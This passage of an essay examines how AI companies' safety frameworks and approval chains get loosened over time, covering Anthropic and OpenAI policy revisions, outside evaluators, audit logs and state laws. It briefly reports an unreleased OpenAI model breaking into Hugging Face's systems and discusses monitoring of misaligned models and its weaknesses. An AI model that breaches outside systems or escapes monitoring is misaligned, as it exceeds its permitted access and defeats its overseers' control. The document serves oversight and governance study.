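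The argument also has a gap. Even if thieves inside the company account for a small share of the risk, that share matters less than the amount of harm they could do. One employee who copied a model and gave it to the wrong people could do a lot of damage. A reviewer would also want to know what resources it would take to keep the protection, which the changelog entry does not cover.

The February 2026 rewrite was far larger. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the recommendations alone. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

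- The tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. A report from the research organization RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

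Whether this counts as gate erosion depends on what replaced the lost commitment. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it publicly grades its progress. These additions are useful, but they serve a different purpose from the old rule, which was supposed to stop a model that lacked the required protection. Under the new policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve a model, but the decision rests on whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. An outsider can check whether a required safeguard exists much more easily than whether that judgment is right.

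Some firm commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have contained the risk. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. In other cases, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision open.

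At the end of April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, along with a right to regular briefings. Anthropic (2026) gave no reason for this in its list of updates. The change gave more power to people who do not work for the company, but it did not give the Trust a vote on the policy, so the trustees cannot reject a weaker rule.

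Version 3.4, in July, bundled five changes. One requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. Another reduces the number of employees who must receive the unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Under the policy, these readers are expected to raise concerns if Anthropic removes too much from the public version, so having fewer of them somewhat weakens that protection.

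A third change concerned the threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research, which Anthropic had already clarified in April. The company would consider this threshold crossed if progress ran at twice the usual rate, plausibly because of automation. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement.

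Suppose that a chip shortage would have reduced the normal ninefold improvement to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without them. Under the July wording, this doubling does not cross the threshold, because the overall rate is no higher than usual. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers would still cross it. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that steady progress may well stay steady.

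This definition may be right, but the same threshold is also used in the rules on outside review and the commitments about competitors, so a narrower reading can postpone several protections at once. The change was also the fourth revision in less than five months after a complete rewrite, which is a lot for a Board to examine closely. As with the shuttle's O-rings, someone should compare the current wording with both the February version and the most recent previous version.

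### OpenAI's revisions

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

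The changelog describes this clause as clarifying a focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that OpenAI's model adds to what is already available. It doesn't name the clause's approvers. Under the procedure in the same document, any later use of the clause would go to the CEO after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

The reasoning is sound up to a point. The biology classifier from earlier misses 3% of harmful requests at its strictest setting and 13% at its loosest. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that misses 40%, someone who tries both models, with independent chances on each, gets a dangerous answer 41.8% of the time under the first company's strict setting and 47.8% under its loose one. Switching to the loose setting therefore adds six percentage points, rather than the ten it would add without the competitor's model.

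The strict setting still helps, but less than it used to. The company decides whether six points is a "meaningful" increase, and it would benefit from deciding that it isn't. The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer doesn't help much either, because a company can take more care than a very careless rival and still take too little. If several companies adopted similar clauses, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

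OpenAI began its next large revision under more pressure. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports two events behind the announcement. OpenAI had found that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI insisted that the new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents both events as signs of growing risk.

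Under the old framework, if a model reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still applying the old framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

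The rule had some effect. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which must have been expensive. But the company wants to resume development and also writes the standard for ending the halt. NASA's booster managers were in much the same position because they could waive their own launch constraint.

The revisions also substantially tightened monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for a major type of training on its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI hadn't been running it on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do, according to chief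 scientist Jakub Pachocki. A company's leaders can evidently approve protections that need much more computing quickly after a scare, but it would have been better to have them before. Requiring more approvals wouldn't have helped if every reviewer had relied on the same low estimate.

Staffing changes can weaken a review even if the rules stay the same. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company described the reorganization as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI then denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

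Both sides seem to agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Constantin, who acknowledged not asking OpenAI for comment before publishing, concluded that no single team had the whole picture any longer. That would be worrying, given how badly the teams of AI agents did when each looked after its own part. But the new arrangement might work as well as the old one if Jain has the time and authority to judge the overall risk. Neither account makes clear who approved the reorganization or whether any safety reviewer had a say in it.

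### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades AI companies on safety. In July 2026, its reviewers found that four companies had weakened their commitments to pause. This finding was the basis for the "moving the goalposts" accusation mentioned at the start. It fits the two cases above, in which Anthropic's February rewrite made its firmest promises to delay depend on competitors, and OpenAI's clause about competitors gave it a way to relax its safeguards.

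*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, scored the overall strength of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

A low score can mean that a company has weak protections or that it describes good ones badly. A company can also earn a high score for an excellent framework that it ignores. Some of the criteria may be unrealistic for AI because they come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers understand the hazards much better. Still, a company that scores 35% would have a weak case for arguing that its original rules were too strict.

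These assessments and Zhu's count of weakened commitments support the same conclusion, but they are not entirely independent, because they all rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. If a company replaced a public promise with a stricter internal rule, a careful reader of the public documents would record a weakened commitment.

### The case for weaker promises

The companies' best argument is that a rule can become harmful when only one company follows it. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to study the most capable models. Anthropic now takes this view. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote its policy, but it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

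The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has argued that clear limits on what an AI company will do can be better than promises it won't keep. A government that believes a company will stop at a certain threshold might put off preparing for models beyond it. If the company was always going to continue, the government would have been better off knowing.

Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its most capable future models, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet and then announced that it was complying with the policy as written. It deserves some credit for rejecting this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and rewriting the commitments openly. The easy definitions would have appeared in a changelog as new detail, perhaps even as a strengthening.

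How persuasive this argument is depends on whether the company would have broken the promise. A promise with a one-in-three chance of surviving a crisis is much less reassuring than it sounds, but it still has some value for the people who would be harmed if the company went ahead. Employees can also cite it when they argue for a delay. Binding rules had also worked before. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better classifiers, because the policy made them a condition for launching new models. The company hopes that public goals will create similar pressure, but missing one doesn't stop a launch.

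The argument about competitors can also be reused indefinitely. If a rival's carelessness justifies loosening one rule today, it can justify loosening another next year if the rival is still careless. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is a weak attempt at a limit. A better limit would be a level of protection that the company keeps regardless of what others do. Anthropic still has some limits of this kind. For example, it plans to maintain or improve its current protections against biological weapons even if competitors do not.

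### When reviewers share an incentive

Reviewers can make the same mistake without sharing any evidence, because they share a reason to approve. People who work for one company usually face the same launch date and worry about the same competitor, and many own shares in the company. Even if they each analyze a proposal carefully and separately, they may all become more willing to accept risk at the same time.

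Suppose three reviewers estimate how many more dangerous requests a model would answer each day if the company raised its classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. The true number is five. Each reviewer draws a separate sample, and their estimates are four, five and seven. In an ordinary month none of them would accept more than three, so all three reject the change. Then a competitor announces a launch, the product team warns that customers are leaving, and each reviewer privately decides that eight a day would be tolerable, so all three approve the change.

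The reviewers' estimates were independent and reasonably accurate, and neither a better sample nor a different AI model would have changed the result. They agreed because the same pressure led each reviewer to change the limit they applied.

Launch pressure can greatly weaken a panel. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly approves 20% of harmful changes in quiet months and 60% just before a launch, with independent errors in both periods. If all three must approve, 0.8% of harmful changes get through in quiet months and 21.6% before a launch. A company that tested its panel by planting harmful proposals only in quiet months would miss this increase, so it should also plant some just before launches.

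An argument, like a deadline, can influence many reviewers at once. If every director accepts that a careful company must not fall behind, each may independently vote for a change that keeps the company competitive. Their votes then add little support beyond the argument itself. Votes can also be correlated across companies, because reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite the other company as the competitor that makes looser rules necessary.

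Agreement of this kind isn't always a mistake. Sometimes a competitor's release does change the balance of risks, and reviewers who ignored it would all be wrong. People at a company also want different things. Some employees joined because they were worried about AI, and a safety team may gain standing by stopping a bad launch. But a company that counts three approvals as three separate opinions should ask whether any of the three people would have been worse off for saying no.

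One remedy is to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows which product will depend on it, as safety frameworks are supposed to do. If the reviewers had written down in January that they would accept at most three dangerous answers a day, they could not have drifted to eight in March without noticing. But the limit offers no protection if the same people can raise it in March by majority vote.

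The other remedy is to give a vote to someone who does not share the incentive. The trustees are the closest example at these companies, since Anthropic has tried to keep them free of financial interest in its success. Anthropic also requires outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company, and prefers reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on AI developers. These reviewers can criticize a report publicly, but neither they nor the Trust can block a policy change.

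Giving the Trust a vote on changes that loosen the policy would be a modest amendment. But trustees who lose nothing when a product is late may block good changes too easily. They also get most of their information from the company, so they could still share the employees' factual mistakes. A Trust vote would be excessive for an ordinary coding filter, but for a promise about biological weapons or about pausing, a somewhat higher rate of wrong rejections seems acceptable.

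### The changes that reviewers stopped

The revisions show that these approval chains let large changes through, but not how often the chains stop one, because companies rarely publish failed proposals.

Suppose the reviewers at one company approve 10 of 40 proposals to loosen its rules and reject the rest, while those at another receive 10 and approve them all. Both changelogs would list 10 loosened rules, and an outside assessor would give both companies the same mark.

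Even a count of rejections would miss some of reviewers' influence, because a proposer who expects an objection may submit a milder change or none at all. OpenAI's clause about competitors has four conditions. A skeptical reviewer may have insisted on some of them, or they may all have been in the first draft.

Decisions to hold back a model are easier for outsiders to see than decisions to keep a rule. When OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, it told reporters, who were already asking about the launch. Outsiders don't expect an amendment to a footnote in the same way, so if the Safety Advisory Group or the Trust persuaded someone to drop such an amendment last year, there would probably be no public trace of it.

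## Change records and outside auditors

A company could preserve evidence of failed proposals by recording every one and letting an outsider read the record. Most public changelogs contain only the new rule and a short reason for it. An audit trail needs more than that to expose gate erosion. For the threshold change, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | Block requests that score 0.50 or more |
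| New text | Block requests that score 0.60 or more, on all products, from March 1 |
| Proposer and reason | Product team; students complain that the model refuses coursework questions |
| Evidence | Of 400 requests sampled from the new band, 398 look harmless and 2 are unclear. Known harmful requests that get through rise from 3 to 5 in 100 |
| Product manager's first verdict | Approve |
| Safety engineer's first verdict | Reject, because the sample contains no long conversations |
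| Verdicts after discussion | Both approve, if the filter on answers catches 95% of the harmful requests that newly get through |
| Earlier attempts | 0.65, rejected on January 12 |
| Total loosening since the baseline | 2 more misses per 100 |
| Outcome on June 1 | Complaints fell by a quarter. The filter catches only 80%, so the condition has failed |

Companies have the least incentive to record the later fields. The rejected attempt at 0.65 is evidence that the reviewers sometimes reject changes. The engineer's first verdict records an objection that is missing from the final vote, and the outcome gives someone a reason to restore the old threshold.

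Recorded outcomes can also show how often the reviewers make some kinds of mistakes. When both reviewers must approve a change, a harmful one takes effect only if both were wrong, so the outcomes reveal their joint errors but not the cases in which one caught what the other missed. Wrong rejections are even harder to find, because nobody sees what a rejected change would have done. Planted proposals, for which the right decision is known in advance, can reveal some of these hidden errors.

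Reviewers may be less frank if they know outsiders will read their objections. In 1993, the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage later found that committee members had become less willing to voice disagreement. A company could reduce this problem by showing individual verdicts only to an outside auditor that checks its records and claims.

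### How a log can show tampering

An audit trail is much less useful if someone can quietly rewrite it. A hash-chained log makes this harder by giving each entry a code that depends on both the entry and the code before it. A toy version, which records only the threshold, works like this:

1. The log starts with the code 1.
2. For each new entry, the company multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the threshold in hundredths and keeps the last three digits. The first entry is 0.60, so its code is 31 × 1 + 60 = 91.
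3. The company gives the newest code to someone outside, who keeps it.
4. Later, an auditor recalculates every code from the log and compares the last one with the outsider's copy.

Suppose the log shows rises to 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and someone later changes the second entry to 0.62 to make that step look smaller:

| Entry | Threshold | Original code | Code after the tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
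| 1 | 0.60 | 091 | 091 |
| 2 | 0.65, changed to 0.62 | 886 | 883 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 536 | 443 |

The outsider holds the code 536, but the altered log produces 443, so the auditor knows that something has changed. The outside copy of the code is essential because anyone who can edit the log can also recalculate all its codes.

A forger could easily cheat this toy formula by changing the last threshold to 1.63, which restores the final code to 536, though someone might notice a threshold above 1. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turn the full text of an entry into a much longer code. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The company can publish the codes without revealing the entries, provided it adds random characters to each entry so that outsiders can't guess a short text and check it against the code.

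A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the product team gives student complaints as its reason for a change but really wants to match a competitor, the false reason still gets a valid code. The chain also can't reveal a change that nobody logged, because the codes still match if the entry never existed.

For technical settings, a company can largely fix the second problem by making the classifier read its threshold from the log. An unlogged change then has no effect, much as in Zhu and Wang's ledger for AI agents. Written policies are harder to protect this way, because people can start to interpret a word differently without editing it.

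### The line missing from OpenAI's changelog

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In the old version, OpenAI had promised to test models it had fine-tuned (trained further) for particular kinds of misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned models and that its list of changes did not mention this.

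The removal may have been defensible, because the new version still called for tests on a model that rarely refuses requests, which covers some of the same risk. But a model that merely stops refusing may be less dangerous than one trained to do a harmful task well. OpenAI's list didn't mention the removal or give a reason for it.

Adler could find the missing commitment because both versions were public. Publishing the complete old and new texts is therefore better protection than publishing a summary of the changes. The people who write the summary decide which changes are important, and they may have proposed some of them.

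Anthropic often publishes a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion, which makes it easier to compare versions of a policy. In May 2026, it listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It listed none for version 3.0, the February rewrite that dropped some of the policy's firmest promises. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have helped.

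Anthropic has also promised to log every later change on its website and in the policy itself. Its records sometimes include its own failures, such as its October 2024 disclosure that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company that hides such failures can easily look more reliable than one that reports them, so outside assessors should be careful not to penalize companies for reporting them.

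### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it removes confidential material from a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

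These duties would make a repeat of the April 2025 omission riskier, but they might not prevent one. The company decides first whether a modification is material, and the law does not require a redline, the reviewers' names or any record of dissent. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, so a false claim could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if someone proved it. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so each penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

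Laws about frameworks also don't cover many of the gates that weaken. For example, raising a classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would not normally change the text of the published framework, so the company would not have to announce it.

*What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings commentary, is more optimistic, arguing that annual framework updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and incident reports create continuous oversight. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI is an advocacy group arguing for stricter federal rules, but its point about verification is correct, because the companies write the reports themselves.

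An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened the working group whose report shaped SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the resulting approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get powers to check their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Public verification is therefore less developed than company disclosure.

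Other jurisdictions have adopted similar rules with some additions:

- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it has the same 30-day rule for material modifications as California's law.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires published frameworks. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year.
- **European Union.** The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why each framework update was made, with a version number and date. They must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming an update.

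The European changelog comes closest to a proper audit trail. The AI Office can see text that a company withholds from the public, which may get only a summary. None of these rules requires an outsider to approve a weaker framework before it takes effect.

### Why somebody has to read the record

A record can help people detect a harmful change but does not prevent one. Suppose the threshold rise lets through five dangerous requests a day and nothing else catches them. If an auditor checks the log every 90 days and always spots the problem, the model will have given an average of 225 dangerous answers by then. Weekly checks would reduce this to about 18. A reviewer who vetoed the change beforehand would prevent all of them.

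The risk of being caught may also deter people from proposing bad changes, but only if whoever reads the log might object and someone has to respond. The product team could read its own log every day and notice only that complaints are falling. An outside auditor might see a failed safety condition in the same log, but would need access to it and either the right to publish the finding or the power to make the company act.

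Employees can sometimes fill this role. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of its policy and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps someone who notices a strange entry in a change record but isn't sure it breaks a rule. But employees share many of the company's incentives, which is the main argument for bringing in outsiders.

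### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, has had some of the deepest access of any outside group. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

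METR had already begun reviewing Anthropic's internal evidence that August. The results show why an outsider needs to see more than the published documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

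A difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2 can matter a lot when a safety rule has a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available in mid-July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was therefore checking how Anthropic applied its own rule, and the Board does not have to approve such applications.

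Access also changed METR's view of Anthropic's safeguards. In a separate review published on October 20, METR agreed that the risk from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's readers face a similar problem, since they can see its conclusions but not always the reasons. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers speed up. METR was able to report the redactions and list the kinds of important evidence they covered. This is much better than silent removal, but readers still can't check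 whether the evidence justifies METR's conclusions.

Heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Its topics were different, though, and details of how a company speeds up its research are probably more commercially sensitive.

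Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information during the acceleration assessment. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Its judgment was therefore partly independent, but much of its evidence came from Anthropic. If a company showed an auditor misleading records, both could easily make the same mistake, like the product manager and the safety engineer who read the same sample.

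### How independent are the outsiders?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

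The second objection is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic chose to invite METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation, although doing so after a critical report would look terrible.

Social ties could also soften a reviewer's judgment, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized the company's 2025 footnote on insiders. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. That access is valuable to a research group, so it could still create pressure.

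METR also records how its own judgments change. When Anthropic revised a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions separately and included an appendix on how its reviews differed. If an auditor quietly replaced its first opinion, readers couldn't see what had changed, just as they couldn't if a company edited its changelog.

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in November 2026. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Four assessors may notice more problems than one would, particularly if they use different methods. But if each looks only within its agreed scope, they could still miss a weakness in how the safeguards work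 together.

METR's work at both companies makes them easier to compare, but any blind spot METR has may affect both assessments. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and that an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field where so few people have the necessary expertise.

### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is the best of existing practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on company statements and examine the organization as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious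 deception by the company.

METR's access at Anthropic goes some way towards Level 2, but the redactions and the company's control over some evidence are good reasons not to rate it higher. Giving an auditor employee-like access does not guarantee that nobody has hidden anything, so the auditor should state which claims it checked independently and which it took from the company.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audits cover governance records and how companies make safety decisions. This matters because an auditor can correctly conclude that a model is safe today while the company is weakening the rules for its next one. To catch gate erosion, the auditor would need to see the old rules, the proposed changes and the reviewers' verdicts, as well as the model's test results.

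An audit can go out of date within days if a model or its safeguards change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one stops being true. For example, if an auditor approves the biology classifier at a threshold of 0.50, the approval should lapse when the company raises the threshold to 0.60. Otherwise the company could keep citing the approval after making the kind of change the auditor was supposed to catch.

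Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they might benefit from a larger market for audits. This does not make their proposals wrong, and some of the proposals would place more demands on auditors, such as a separate body to inspect them and remove the accreditation of bad ones.

### Who pays the auditor?

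Brundage and colleagues call for new payment models because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a well-known example. In 2000, it earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

One scandal can't show how often payment influences an audit, and broader evidence from financial auditing is mixed. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between how much struggling companies paid their auditors for other services and whether the auditors warned that the companies might fail. Auditors also have reputations to protect and can face lawsuits. But the study compared companies that paid more with companies that paid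 less, and all of them paid their own auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo and colleagues, offers more direct evidence from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, although it concerned pollution audits. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

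For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements and later paid auditors more for accurate results. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. It does show that client-paid audits can be very misleading and that better incentives can help a lot.

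AI companies could copy much of this by paying into a common fund that assigned and paid their auditors. A second auditor could then repeat a sample of the checks. Auditing safety rules would be harder than measuring factory smoke, because no simple instrument can show whether a rule has become too weak. But the second auditor could still rerun the known harmful requests or check whether the changelog omitted a deleted commitment.

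### Who can block a change?

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. The companies also have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for technical controls in place, so the auditors may be hired a month before there is a standard to audit against.

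The new auditors could be excellent, but a promise to hire one does not settle the questions that matter most:

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the December pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Left open |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays | Left open |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information | OpenAI can require it for confidential information | Left open |
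| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR takes none; the others' terms may differ | The company hires the auditor |
| Power to block a rule change | None | None | None promised |

The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. This review could matter more than the hiring deadline if the auditor reports directly to directors willing to overrule management, because an auditor who reports only to the team that wants the change has much less influence.

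A company could give outsiders influence without a permanent veto. It could publish any proposed loosening 30 days before it took effect and let an auditor refer serious objections to the board, which would have to approve the change again. Changes that tighten the rules and emergency fixes could skip the wait. Under California's law, by contrast, the public may learn of a change up to 30 days afterwards.

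In the threshold example, waiting 30 days would prevent 150 dangerous answers if the proposal turned out to be a mistake, but it would also block 29,850 harmless questions.
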